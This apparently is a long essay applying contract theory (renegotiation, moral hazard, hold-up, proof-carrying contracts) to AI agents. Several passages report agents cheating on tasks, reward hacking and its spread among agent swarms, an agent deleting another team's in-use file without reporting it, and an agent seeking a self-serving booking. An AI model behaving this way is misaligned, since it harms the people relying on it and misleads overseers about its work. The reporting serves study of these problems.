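If the value of the good is also uncertain, the contract has to get A to reveal it. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) sets out a procedure for this. Suppose both agents know that the good is worth 10 to A but can't prove it, and A claims it is worth only 6 in order to pay less.

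1. B challenges the claim, and A must pay B a fine of, say, 20.
2. B offers A the good for 8. If it were really worth 6, A would refuse. Since it is worth 10, A gains 2 by accepting.
3. If A accepts, this exposes the lie and B keeps the fine. If A refuses, the challenge fails and B pays 40 to a third party.

B therefore gains by challenging A's report if it is false and loses if it is true. A can foresee this and reports the true value, so in equilibrium nobody challenges a report or pays a fine.

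The irrelevance theorem holds only if both parties know the facts when the time comes to act and a court can check whether a proposed action is feasible. Maskin also stresses that the theorem deals with events the parties can't describe, and that facts an enforcer can't verify may still cause losses.

Maskin and Tirole give examples where description does matter. In one, a worker makes a widget that turns out blue if the worker made an effort and red otherwise. If the parties could foresee the colours, they could make payment depend on the widget being blue. If not, they can't recover this information later by asking what the widget is worth, because the buyer values both colours equally.

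Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, and the economist Ilya Segal answered Maskin and Tirole with models in which the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. The weak point in the procedure above is the 40 that B must pay a third party if a challenge fails. Just before B pays, both agents would do better to cancel the payment and split the money. If A expects to get 20 this way, it will refuse the good even though it lied, because accepting would earn it only 2. B receives a fine of 20 but gives up 20 to A, so it gains nothing by exposing the lie. In the models of Segal and of Hart and Moore, which have a vast number of possible states, mechanisms do no better than no contract at all.

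Maskin replies that a lottery can replace the payment to the third party. If B's challenge fails, B either pays A a large sum or receives the same sum from A, with equal probability. The average payment is zero, so if A is indifferent to risk, it gains nothing by making a valid challenge fail. But if B is risk-averse, the lottery is a severe punishment. A computer can make the draw at the moment A decides, which leaves no time to renegotiate.

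Hart says that the case against Maskin and Tirole needs strong assumptions that he isn't comfortable with, including that both parties are indifferent to risk and can't use third parties. But he also knows of no real contract that uses the kind of mechanism Maskin and Tirole propose, and he concludes that people aren't fully rational. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect parties to forecast their payoffs.

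AI agents could remove some of the practical obstacles, because software can follow a long procedure exactly and a platform can carry out a penalty immediately. But a firm whose agents make thousands of small deals may care little about the risk in any one of them, so the threat of a lottery would do little to deter it. The agents must also forecast payoffs and understand the procedure. Some models in CoopEval struggled even with the much simpler task of delegating to a mediator.

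This debate affects how widely the theorem of Huang and colleagues applies. They set the irrelevance theorem aside partly because Hart, Moore and Segal disputed its assumption that parties can rule out renegotiation. That objection would be weaker if a platform could reliably prevent agents from renegotiating.

### Whether AI will make contracts nearly complete

AI might also reduce the gaps directly by making contracts cheaper to write. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating, and making and enforcing contracts. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and they treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

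In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) considers whether cheap drafting could lead to nearly complete contracts. The essay draws on work by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who distinguish the cost of foreseeing and drafting terms from the cost of proving a breach later. They find that even a tiny drafting cost makes it best to leave a contract incomplete, however much is at stake. The cost of proof doesn't have this effect, because the parties pay it only for events that actually happen.

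Rinehart explains the difference with a contract that grades performance. Each new grade needs rules to distinguish it from the others, so the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. Ten grades form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Each extra grade also covers a narrower range of cases and adds less value. Eventually, another grade isn't worth the work of writing its rules.

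If AI can draft clauses and think of unusual cases at almost no cost, contracts will become more detailed. But the same result implies that they will stay incomplete as long as drafting costs anything. Sajja and Zimmermann found that current models also leave out contingencies that they could easily put into words.

Rinehart also warns that an AI system's logs, or its own explanation of what it did, may not meet a court's standard of proof. Many systems also behave partly at random, which makes it harder to tell a deliberate breach from an accident. Rinehart adds that US states restrict who may draft legal documents for others, so courts might reject contracts that agents negotiate.

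Making contracts easier to draft doesn't remove the strategic reasons for gaps. A supplier that leaves out a clause about trouble at its factory to hide the problem would still leave it out if the clause took no effort to write.

AI is more likely to produce nearly complete contracts for routine transactions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) presents a system that carries out an agent's action only after checking a proof that the contract allows it. The paper acknowledges that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms. But many agreements cover recurring operations such as payments, bookings and access to documents, and the parties can reuse reviewed templates for these.

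A and B can already describe road days and rail days clearly in their transport contract, but the escrow service can't tell which kind of day it is. A reliable feed of road and rail conditions would solve this problem in a way that a longer or better-drafted contract wouldn't.

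## Actions that cannot be verified

So far, the escrow service could prove every breach by A or B, so any fine above 2 was enough. Suppose instead that it can prove skimping only with probability p. An agent that skimps on a cooperating partner then pays a fine of pF on average, which leaves it with 5 − pF. Cooperating earns 3, which is better only if the fine F exceeds 2/p. The fine of 2.5 therefore works only if p is above 0.8. If the service proves half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 4. At p = 0.1 it must exceed 20, which is more than six times what each agent earns from an honest deal, and an agent may not have that much.

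Enforcers can also punish the innocent. If the service wrongly fines a cooperating agent with probability q, that agent loses qF on average, and the fine must exceed 2/(p − q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, that is 40. Two honest agents still earn 3 each on average, because the wrongful fines they pay each other cancel out. But in about one deal in ten, one wrongly pays the other 40. If q is as high as p, the evidence doesn't separate honest agents from dishonest ones, and no fine works.

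A low probability of detection, p, is less of a problem than evidence that fits both honest and dishonest conduct. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) notes that if a monitor has some chance of catching any shirking, whatever else happens, the parties can do almost as well as if they could observe every action, because a large enough penalty makes up for rare detection. But he adds that real monitors are seldom that good.

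Cheating by an AI agent may be hard to prove even with a complete log of its actions. Meta's HackBench, which 杨 (2026) describes in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, contains 169 logs of AI research agents at work. The agents really cheated in 41 of the logs, and the researchers inserted cheating commands into normal runs for the other 128. Most of the logs are more than a million characters long. They contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one is part of the cheating. Eight models tried to find the cheating commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the commands a model found and how many of its accusations were correct. Six of the eight scored below 53, though newer models may do better. Some models flagged many harmless commands, and others missed much of the cheating.

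### Hidden effort

Now suppose the contract rules out open defection, so neither agent can skimp in any way the escrow service could prove. Each agent still chooses how much effort to make. A high-effort agent checks its figures before sending them, while a low-effort agent sends unchecked figures in a correctly formatted file. The escrow service receives the same receipt either way. The table lists A's payoff first.

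| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| **A makes low effort** | 3.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Low effort earns an agent more whether its partner chooses high effort (3.5 instead of 3) or low effort (2 instead of 1), so both choose it and earn 2 each. The contract has raised their total from 2 to 4, but high effort from both would have raised it to 6. Agents that gave enough weight to each other's payoffs would choose high effort. No fine can make self-interested agents do the same as long as the evidence is the same whatever they do.

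Economists call this problem moral hazard. One party takes an action that affects another party, who can't observe the action and so can't make a contract depend on it. The contract can still depend on results, though these are partly due to luck. Suppose the final customer rejects an agent's part of the work 60% of the time after low effort and 10% after high effort. High effort then lowers the chance of rejection by 50 percentage points and costs the agent at most 1. If the agent must pay its partner a fine above 2 for each rejection, high effort is better for the agent whatever the partner does.

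With this fine, agents that care only about their average payoff reach the best outcome. But a hard-working agent still pays the fine one time in ten through bad luck, and a risk-averse agent will want compensation for that risk. Holmström proves that, under standard conditions, a contract with a risk-averse agent is strictly worse when the agent's action is hidden than when it is visible.

In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed wage for an effort of 1. Since the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the repairman's pay has to rise with the running time. This exposes him to luck, so under the best contract he exerts an effort of only 1/2, and the combined welfare of the two falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

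Better evidence reduces this loss. Holmström shows that any additional signal, however noisy, can improve the contract for both sides if it provides information about the action that the existing evidence lacks. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, illustrates this with burglary insurance. An owner's care makes a break-in less likely but does not affect how much the burglar takes. The insurer should therefore encourage care by making the owner bear a fixed amount of any loss, regardless of its size.

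By the same principle, knowing when B's file arrived does not help in judging whether B checked its figures. The results of other agents that did similar work that day could help, because they show how hard the work was. But Holmström warns that comparing agents who work together can discourage them from cooperating or lead them to collude.

### When agents produce a result together

Evidence about results is less useful if the agents produce a single result together. The payoffs in the hidden-effort table fit such a partnership. Suppose high effort lowers an agent's payoff by 2.5, and the joint project is worth 11 if both make the effort, 7 if only one does and 4 if neither does. The agents split the value equally. If both work hard, each gets 5.5, which leaves 3 after subtracting 2.5 for effort. If only one works hard, it is left with 1 and the other gets 3.5. High effort always adds at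 least 3 to the project's value, more than the 2.5 it takes from the agent, but the agent receives only half of the increase.

No contract that always divides the whole value between A and B can solve this. To keep A working, A's share must fall by at least 2.5 when the value drops from 11 to 7, and so must B's. The value is 7 whichever of them shirked, so the contract has to cut both shares at once, by at least 5 in total. But the value has fallen by only 4, so their shares can't fall by more than 4 in total. Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

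That paper's remedy is to let an outsider take some of the money when the result is poor. If each agent gets 2.5 and the outsider gets 2 when the project is worth 7, a shirker earns 2.5 instead of the 3 it could have earned, so high effort by both agents is an equilibrium. But the outsider now profits from shirking and could secretly pay A 1 to shirk, which would leave both A and the outsider better off. And once the project has turned out badly, A and B would both prefer to cancel the penalty.

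### Paying for what can be measured

For some work, the result is as hard to judge as the effort. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of a surgeon, whom nobody can watch perfectly at all times and whose results are a problematic basis for pay. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why paying for only the measurable parts of such work can be worse than offering no incentive. If a worker divides time between several tasks, a reward for one draws effort away from the others.

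Suppose B has ten hours to write a market analysis for A. B can spend them adding companies, which the escrow service can count, or checking figures, which the service can't measure. Assume the value of the analysis is the hours spent adding companies multiplied by the hours spent checking figures. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If A pays a bonus for each company, B spends all ten hours adding companies, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0. If A pays a fixed fee instead, B has no reason to favour either task and might as well divide its time as A asks.

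Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, where strong but misdirected bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts, and concludes that firms often do best without strong financial incentives. This advice depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, which an AI agent might not do. If the agent's principal pays for computing power by the minute, a fixed fee gives the principal a reason to have the agent do as little as the contract allows.

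### Proof before action

Fines and bonuses depend on working out afterwards what an agent did, whereas *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, requires proof before the agent acts. It is probably the strongest current design for enforcing agreements with agents that the other party can't trust. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by requesting a tool through the Airlock, such as one that books hotels. Each request must include a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause of the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock blocks the request if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy, but finding one can take a lot of work, which falls on the agent making the request.

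The main example is a contract in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the designated consulate. The Airlock holds the passport, along with a separate €300 in escrow that goes to the agency when the job is done. Both sides agree beforehand on an AI model to rate the hotels from photos and reviews, and on the prompt it will use.

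In the paper's sample session, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking can't go through. The agent asks for a new rating but gets the stored one again. It then books a hotel with a rating of 8 for €900. The Airlock checks only the action, so it doesn't have to detect that the agent was acting in the agency's interest.

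To state what the agent must prove, let s be the record of the job so far, covering things like spending and bookings. C(s) means that this record satisfies all the clauses, and D(s, s′) means that the requested action could change the record from s to s′. For every s that fits what the agent can see, and every s′, it must prove:

If C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′).

If the agent has committed €900 and wants to make a booking capped at €500, the total can't exceed €1,400, which is within budget, so the system allows the booking. The agent could spend €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two. A simpler system that capped each night at €600 would also protect the budget, but it would block this plan even though it costs only €1,900.

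Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and they stay true through everything it does, both at the agent's request and by itself between requests. The proof applies to any agent that can act only through the Airlock, including a malicious one or one that an outsider has hijacked.

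The theorem also covers how the contract ends. The Airlock pays the agency only if the bookings and the visa are in place when the payment begins. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the Airlock starts to refund the family. The family can't withhold payment for a finished job, because the payment doesn't require the family's approval. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job or find the proofs it needs in time.

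### From the record to the world

This guarantee is about the Airlock's record. Whether it extends to the actual trip depends on coverage, fidelity and adequacy.

Coverage means that each tool's description includes everything the tool might do to the record, along with any outside changes while it runs. Suppose a booking can add a fee to the recorded spending, but the tool's description omits it. The agent could then correctly prove that the booking, as described, fits the €2,000 budget, and the fee could still push the recorded total over that limit.

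Fidelity means the record continues to describe the world accurately. For each payment, the Airlock records a limit r before it sends an instruction to the payment provider. The provider then authorises charges up to a limit u, and the merchant charges an amount a. If a ≤ u ≤ r for every payment, and the recorded limits add up to no more than €2,000, the family can't pay more than €2,000. The Airlock can ensure u ≤ r by controlling who sends instructions, but only the provider can ensure a ≤ u, so the parties have to rely on the provider for that.

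Fidelity also depends on what an entry in the record means. If a hotel confirms a booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, an entry that the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday is still true, but an entry that the room is reserved has become false. The contract has to specify whether it requires the confirmation or the room. If it requires the room, someone must be responsible for what the hotel does after Monday.

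Adequacy means that satisfying the clauses gives the parties what they want. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. An agent could satisfy every clause, with every entry in the record accurate, and still book a trip that nobody can take. It would have broken no term of the contract, so there would be no violation to prove or fine.

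The hotel ratings are a weak point for a similar reason. Because the contract treats the model's rating as the truth, the agency can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But a hotel could word its description to get a high rating it doesn't deserve. The proof would still correctly show that the recorded rating is at least 7, which is all the contract requires.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi suggest ways to reduce these risks. Before the parties sign, other AI agents could explain the clauses in ordinary language and search for bad outcomes that would satisfy them, such as the mismatched trip. The parties could also test the rating model on borderline and misleading cases, and record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. These proposals still need testing. Deposits or insurance could cover some losses, but a payout can be automatic only if the failure shows up in the records.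 If the available evidence can't reveal a failure, the parties must find more evidence or accept the risk.

The travel contract also leaves the agent's effort hidden. It can require a hotel rating of at least 7 but can't easily require a careful search. Suppose a €600 hotel rated 7 pays the agency a commission and a €400 hotel rated 9 doesn't. The agent can book the first and still prove that it kept the contract. Proofs protect the family from a bad hotel, an overspent budget and a misplaced passport, but they give the agent no reason to do better than the contract requires.

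### Data feeds

Contracts on a blockchain have the same gap. A self-executing contract can't directly observe a road or a hotel, so it relies on a data feed, often called an oracle, for facts about the world. Technical checks can establish where the data came from and that nobody altered it on the way. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that the data's meaning still depends on what the source represents. In the transport contract, a feed could prove that the road authority had listed a road as open, but the road might still be the worse route for chilled food that day.

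An imperfect feed can still be useful. The right route gives A and B a total of 10, and the wrong one gives 4. If the contract follows a feed that is wrong on a share e of days, the average total is 10 − 6e. If the feed is wrong one day in ten, the average is 9.4, compared with 7 for a contract that fixes the route in advance. Any feed that is right more than half the time gives a higher average than fixing the route.

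This calculation assumes the errors are accidental. B saves 2 whenever it goes by road, so it gains from every rail day that the feed lists as a road day. If B could influence the feed, B would want it to show road every day, and the average would return to 7. Combining several sources helps if they fail independently, but not if they all rely on the same faulty measurement.

### How often agents meet the check but not the goal

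The gap between a check and its purpose matters more if agents tend to exploit it. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni notes that researchers usually detect it through human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. The benchmark's tasks instead contain known opportunities to cheat, so software can reliably detect when an agent takes one.

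Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the ranking, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

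In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. The work would have passed a check of free space alone. A contract could forbid deleting files in use, but the rule would work only if someone had thought to include it beforehand and the system could detect which files were in use.

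The exact rates are uncertain because each model attempted each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, for example, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also come from tests of single agents, not from contracts with fines, so they don't measure how often an agent would cheat a trading partner. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise, so the same contract with the same checks could work well with one model and badly with another.

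Cheating can also spread from agent to agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, much as an escrow service releases payment when a coded condition holds, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

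Catching a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it, and most did so even when its label showed that it had been rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rejection is milder than a fine, so agents that stood to lose money might behave differently. But enforcers often publish breaches to warn others, and Vaid's results suggest that a public record with enough detail to copy could teach agents to cheat. If p is low, many of the copies would go unpunished.

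## Renegotiation after the agreement is signed

Renegotiation means that the parties agree to replace terms of an agreement already in force. Even if an enforcer can prove and punish a breach, the two agents may renegotiate afterwards to drop the punishment.

Parties often have good reasons to renegotiate. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* points out that their objectives change as they learn more. For example, two firms may choose terms that share a risk, but once they know the outcome, there is no risk left to share and other terms may suit both better.

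Renegotiation can also fill gaps in a contract. Suppose the transport contract between A and B always requires road. If they switch to rail on a rail day, A gains 8 and B loses 2. If A pays B 5 to switch, each ends up 3 better off. Doing this on every rail day raises the agents' average total from 7 to 10, even though the escrow service still can't tell which days are rail days.

But agents that expect to renegotiate also behave differently beforehand, and this can defeat the purpose of the agreement.

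### Penalties that both sides would rather cancel

Suppose each agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma deposits 3 with an escrow service that destroys the deposit of any agent that defects. Defecting on a cooperating partner gains an agent 2, so the threat of losing 3 should deter it. If A defects anyway, destroying its deposit won't help B, so both agents would do better if the escrow service released the money and they split it.

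| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
| **A defects, deposit destroyed** | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects, agents split the deposit** | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A loses only 1.5 and ends with 3.5, which is more than it would have earned by cooperating. Renegotiation in effect turns the deposit into a fine of 1.5 paid to the victim, and since A can foresee this, the deposit doesn't deter A. A deposit above 4 would work if the agents always split it evenly. But B gets nothing if the money is destroyed, so a tough negotiator in A's position might get B to settle for 0.1.

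Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, study the general problem of renegotiation after signing. Contracts often rely on threats that would hurt every party if carried out, assuming that nobody will trigger them. If the parties can renegotiate when a threat is due, the threat no longer constrains what they do before then.

A and B won't agree to cancel a fine in this way if it is paid to B, the victim. Waiving a fine of 2.5 would make B worse off unless A paid it at least 2.5 in some other form.

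However, B now profits from a finding that A broke the agreement. An honest deal earns B 3, so B still prefers one if the fine is 2.5 but would rather be cheated if the fine is above 3. An enforcer that can prove only half of all breaches needs a fine above 4. With a fine that high, B might provoke a breach, for instance by sending its data late so that A misses a deadline.

False accusations are tempting even when the fine is small. If one in five succeeds, a fine of 2.5 earns the accuser 0.5 on average. Charging 0.7 for each failed complaint would remove this gain, but it would also discourage honest victims with weak evidence.

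The deposit could instead go to a third party, which has no reason to give it back once A has defected. But the third party, like the outsider in the joint project, could collude with A, for example by agreeing in advance to return 2 of the 3. Maskin and Moore acknowledge this danger and leave open whether a contract can rule it out.

### Punishments that survive renegotiation

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a defector by withdrawing cooperation. In the CoopEval proof for repeated games, one defection leads both players to defect from then on. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that such threats would be carried out. If A defects once, permanent punishment would lower B's payoff by 2 in every later round, so B might propose that they overlook the defection and keep cooperating.

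Farrell and Maskin therefore look for equilibria that are "weakly renegotiation-proof". An equilibrium specifies how the players will continue after every possible history. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation is worse for both players than another of its continuations. Otherwise, players who had reached the worse continuation could agree to switch to the better one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives renegotiation if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after each round, A and B have an 80% chance of playing another. If A defects, it must cooperate in the next round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. B earns 5 in the punishment round instead of the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to forgive A.

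A expects 15 in total if it always cooperates. If it defects once and accepts the punishment, it expects 5 + 0 + 0.64 × 15 = 14.6, so it does better to cooperate. Once the punishment begins, A also does better to accept it. Accepting gives A 12, while defecting again would earn 1 immediately but restart the punishment, for a total of 10.6.

This calculation assumes that the agents can't pay each other. If they can, A could pay B 2.5 to skip the punishment. A cooperative round yields a total of 6 and the punishment round yields 5, so each agent would be 0.5 better off. A's expected total after defecting would then be exactly 15, and the deterrent would be gone. A longer punishment would restore it.

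Renegotiation limits cooperation more severely in other games. Farrell and Maskin analyse two firms that compete on price and could collude to maximise their joint profit. Patient firms can sustain this only if each receives at least almost a third of the profit. With a more unequal split, the favoured firm cannot punish the other without hurting itself. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, renegotiation rules out every payoff except that of the one-round equilibrium.

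Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired the proof with slightly stricter conditions (*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, 2019). The calculation for A and B doesn't depend on that proof.

Some agreements are meant to deter an outsider. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that makes a contract with its workers to keep competitors out of its market. The contract might commit the firm to high production if a competitor enters. But after entry, the firm and its workers would renegotiate the contract to cut production, because both would gain. If everyone has the same information, the competitor can predict this and ignore the threat. The threat can work if the firm or the workers have private information, because this can prevent them from agreeing on the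 cut.

### Investments that a partner can exploit

Renegotiation can also discourage an agent from preparing for a deal. Suppose B can spend 6 to adapt its service to A's systems. The service is worth 10 to A if adapted and nothing if not, and the adapted version is worth nothing to anyone else. Adapting would create a net gain of 4. But if the agents agree on a price afterwards and split the 10 evenly, B gets 5 after spending 6. B foresees the loss and doesn't adapt the service. This is another case of hold-up, because A takes part of the return on B's investment.

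Setting the price in advance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the contract lets A buy the service for 9 or refuse it. A should accept only if B has adapted. But after B has spent the 6, A can refuse anyway and offer 5 under a new contract. B will take it, because 5 is better than nothing.

Hart and Moore set out the standard model of contract renegotiation in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a court can tell whether the parties traded but not which of them prevented a trade. Contracts then generally fail to produce the best level of investment.

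Maskin and Moore prove that no contract between A and B alone can get B to adapt if both agents are indifferent to risk, split the gains from renegotiation evenly and can't prove to an outsider whether B adapted. The contract can at most base the outcome on what both agents report. If B reports that it adapted and A denies it, the enforcer can't tell who is lying, so the contract must prescribe the same outcome whether or not B adapted.

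If a dispute over B's report ends in a trade at a set price, A pays the same whether B adapted or not. If it ends in no trade, the agents renegotiate, and A pays 5 for an adapted service and nothing for an unadapted one. A can always dispute a true report, and B can always make a false one, so neither agent will accept worse terms than it would get from such a dispute. Adapting can therefore raise B's income by at most 5, which is less than the 6 it costs.

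A third party can again help. Suppose that when B reports that it has adapted, A must either agree and pay B 10, or dispute the report and pay the third party 7.5. After a dispute, the agents may still renegotiate.

If B did adapt, A breaks even by agreeing. If A disputes, it loses 7.5 and then gains 5 from the renegotiated deal, a net loss of 2.5. If B didn't adapt, agreeing costs A 10 and disputing costs it 7.5. A therefore disputes only false reports, and B earns 4 by adapting. B could share this gain by paying A in advance. But the scheme fails if the third party secretly refunds A's 7.5.

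### Contracts that solve hold-up

Contracts work much better when an investment benefits the investor directly. Suppose B's service is worth 20 to A and costs B 15 to supply. B can cut that cost to 5 by spending 6 on tools that are useful only for this job. Without a contract, the agents split the gains from trade evenly, so B gets 2.5 without the tools and 7.5 with them. The tools raise B's share by 5, which is less than the 6 they cost, so B doesn't buy them.

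Suppose B now has the right to deliver the service for a fixed price of 17. B earns 2 without the tools and 12 with them, so it buys them. A can't force the price down, because B can deliver and collect the 17.

This is an option contract. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, show that such contracts produce efficient investment and trade in Hart and Moore's model if courts can verify delivery. A payment platform can often verify delivery of digital goods.

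Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) find that a simple fixed-price contract, backed by the usual legal remedies for breach, can often give efficient incentives. Investing brings too little reward in some situations because of hold-up and too much in others because of breach remedies, and a suitable contract balances the two effects. *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (Rogerson, 1992) shows that groups of any size can reach the best outcome under several assumptions about which information is private.

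An option contract would not help in the adaptation example, because B could deliver the unadapted service and collect the price. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call an investment "cooperative" if it directly benefits the investor's partner and "selfish" if it benefits the investor. Their main result, as summarised in Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, is that contracts have no value if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate.

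AI agents may be able to avoid this result by making the investment verifiable. For instance, if adapting means converting B's output to A's data format, the agents could agree on an automatic test and make payment depend on passing it. A test is harder to write if adapting means learning what A's customers want.

People also invest more than the theory predicts. Hoppe and Schmitz found in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem*, a laboratory experiment with 490 participants, that option contracts significantly improved incentives for cooperative investment, even though they should be useless under standard theory. One explanation, from later work by Hart and Moore, is that people treat the contract as a reference point for what they are entitled to. A buyer who tried to force down an agreed price might then meet resistance from a person, but not from an AI agent that only compared 5 with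 nothing.

The timing of investment matters too. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and find that patient parties need not underinvest. Holdup may therefore be less of a problem than the example suggests for agents that can adapt in small steps while they bargain.

Even making a contract can expose an agent to hold-up if it must first spend resources studying the deal. Anderlini and Felli (1997) explain in *Costly Coasian Contracts* why a preliminary contract to compensate the agent for those resources may not help. The parties would also have to spend resources on the preliminary contract, which creates the same problem.

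### What self-executing code changes

A self-executing contract can be written so that nobody can amend it. If a program destroys A's deposit as soon as it detects a defection, there is nothing left to split and A loses the full 3. Maskin proposes punishing risk-averse parties with a lottery, which relies on similar speed, but he and Moore disagree about whether the lottery is practical.

Speed doesn't help if the program has to wait for one of the parties to act. Suppose it destroys A's deposit only after B reports that A defected. B gains nothing by reporting, so A can pay B 1.5 not to report. The outcome is the same as if they had split the deposit, although nobody has changed the program. To prevent this, the program needs evidence from a source neither agent controls.

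The agents can also sign a second contract that offsets the first. Suppose an unchangeable program makes B pay A a fine of 10 whenever B goes by rail. On a rail day, A can sign another contract with B that refunds the fine and pays B 5 more for switching to rail. The program still runs as written, but it no longer affects what B does.

A second contract is useful here, but it can also undo a commitment that the agents need. In the adaptation example, an unchangeable contract at a price of 9 won't protect B if A can refuse it and buy the same service for 5 under a new one. To prevent this, the platform would have to control every way A and B could trade.

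Preventing some renegotiation can still help. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* cites a result by the economist Joel Watson about contracts that ask the parties to report what they know. These contracts can achieve the most if the parties can't renegotiate, less if they can renegotiate before reporting, and the least if they can renegotiate afterwards. A platform that can't stop all renegotiation should therefore try to carry out the terms immediately after the agents report.

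### Commitment and adaptation

Suppose a platform could make 9 the only price at which A and B can trade. If B adapts, A will pay 9, because otherwise it would lose a service worth 10. B earns 3, so the hold-up problem is solved.

But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that A's needs change after B has adapted, making the service worth only 5 to A. A then refuses to pay 9, the platform blocks any lower price, and the agents lose a trade worth 5. B still adapts, because it expects 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 in return for the 6 it spends on adapting. B would not adapt if the chance of a change were above one in three.

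| Rule for changing the price | Does B adapt? | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can always change it | No | 0 |
| Nobody can ever change it | Yes | 1.5 |
| It changes only if A's needs have changed | Yes | 2.75 |

The last rule is best, but someone has to determine whether A's needs have really changed. If a public record shows the change, the contract can refer to that record. Otherwise B must decide, and the result depends on B's cooperative competence.

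Suppose B lowers the price to 4 whenever it believes A's request for a lower price. If B believes every request, A will always make one, and B won't recover its 6. If B grants only genuine requests, it earns 7.75 on average. Adapting is still worthwhile for B as long as it grants fewer than about 46% of the false requests.

Without a platform to block other prices, B also needs a disposition to refuse unfair revisions, even when accepting one would earn it more. By the time A makes a false request, B has already spent its 6. If A then threatens to walk away, B earns 4 by giving in and nothing if it refuses and A leaves. An agent that always takes the best offer still available will give in, and a partner that knows this will make the threat.

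An agent can also exploit its partner by insisting on the original terms, so refusing every change would not solve the problem. In *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, Bolton quotes the economist Benjamin Klein's argument that court enforcement of written terms may be the means of hold-up. In the transport example, switching to rail costs B 2 and benefits A by 8. If the contract requires road, B could take advantage of A's request to switch by demanding 7.9 for its consent.

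An agent has to judge a request to renegotiate by whether circumstances have changed since the signing and how the price of consent compares with the cost of the change, not by who makes the request. Bolton asks whether the legal duty to perform a contract in good faith can prevent opportunistic renegotiation. A court applying this duty would need to make the same judgements, usually with less information than the agents have.

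Agents must also notice when a revision would benefit both sides. In one experiment, language-model agents revised inefficient contracts in only 12.2% of the relevant rounds.

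## Agents that can leave or deal outside the system

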